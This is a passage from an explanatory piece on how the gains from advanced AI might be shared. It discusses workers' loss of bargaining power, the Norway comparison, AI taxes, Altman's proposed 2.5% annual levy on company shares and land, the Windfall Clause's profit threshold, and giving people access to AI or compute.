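### Bargaining power

Workers can claim a share of the gains partly because employers need them and governments depend on their taxes. Amodei fears that this leverage could disappear. He argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that a small group with enormous wealth could come to control government policy.

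Oil states are a partial comparison, because their governments can fund themselves with revenue that few people help to produce. Many of them are undemocratic. But Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund. Its experience suggests that people can keep their share of income they did not work for if they have strong institutions before it arrives. Handloom weavers did not have this protection, since most of them could not vote.

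A country that waits to see whether wages collapse before deciding how to share the gains may by then find it much harder to tax those who would have to pay.

### Proposed remedies

Most proposals would tax the gains, hold companies to a promise to give some of them away, or share access to AI itself:

| Proposal | Who would pay | Does it help people in other countries? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
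| Taxes on AI companies, capital or high incomes | Owners, and perhaps customers | Only if governments agree to share the revenue | Rich countries collect most of the money |
| Windfall Clause | AI companies with enormous profits | Yes, if the promise includes them | Few companies may ever reach the threshold |
| Free or subsidised access to AI | AI companies or governments | Yes | Useless without power, devices and other complements |

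Amodei favours progressive taxation, perhaps aimed specifically at AI companies. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that some of the winners' gains are unearned, so a government could tax those gains without discouraging much useful work.

Altman proposed a version of this in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), which he discussed with the tax economist William Gale in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). Large companies would pay 2.5 per cent of their market value each year in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of their land. The tax would raise money even from a valuable company that reports no profit, like Anthropic. Every adult American would receive an equal part of the proceeds, but people in other countries, such as garment workers in Ethiopia, would receive nothing.

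To help poorer countries, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest international rules that let each country tax digital sales within its borders, along with a worldwide minimum tax on capital. But a tax on AI services might raise their price and so reduce access where it is already low.

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes a binding promise as an alternative. AI companies would commit, before anyone knows which of them will succeed, to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1 per cent of world output. The promise costs little now because most companies will never have to keep it.

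World output is about 120 trillion dollars a year, so that threshold would be 1.2 trillion. NVIDIA's annual profits are currently running at about a fifth of that. Amodei imagines AI and chip companies with combined revenue of 3 trillion dollars a year. At NVIDIA's margin, they would make about 1.7 trillion in profit, but if three companies shared it equally, none would reach the threshold. A lower threshold would raise more money but make companies less willing to sign. Amodei and Anthropic's other founders have separately pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. That pledge has no threshold, but the founders would choose who benefits.

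The most direct proposal is to give people AI. In *Three Observations*, Altman floated a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues, distinguishes between giving countries access to AI systems, the chips and data to build their own, and money. Access is the cheapest and could start at once, but the supplier or its government can withdraw it, as happened with Babylon's telemedicine service in Rwanda. Chips give a country more independence, but only if it has the engineers and electricity to use them. Money lets people buy what they lack most, which may be a phone or a drug.

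Altman and Pachocki compare the spread of AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. Most American farms waited longer. In the mid-1930s only about one in ten had grid power, because private companies saw little profit in running lines to scattered houses. The federal government then began lending money at low interest to farmers' cooperatives, which built the lines, and within about twenty years nearly all farms had electricity.
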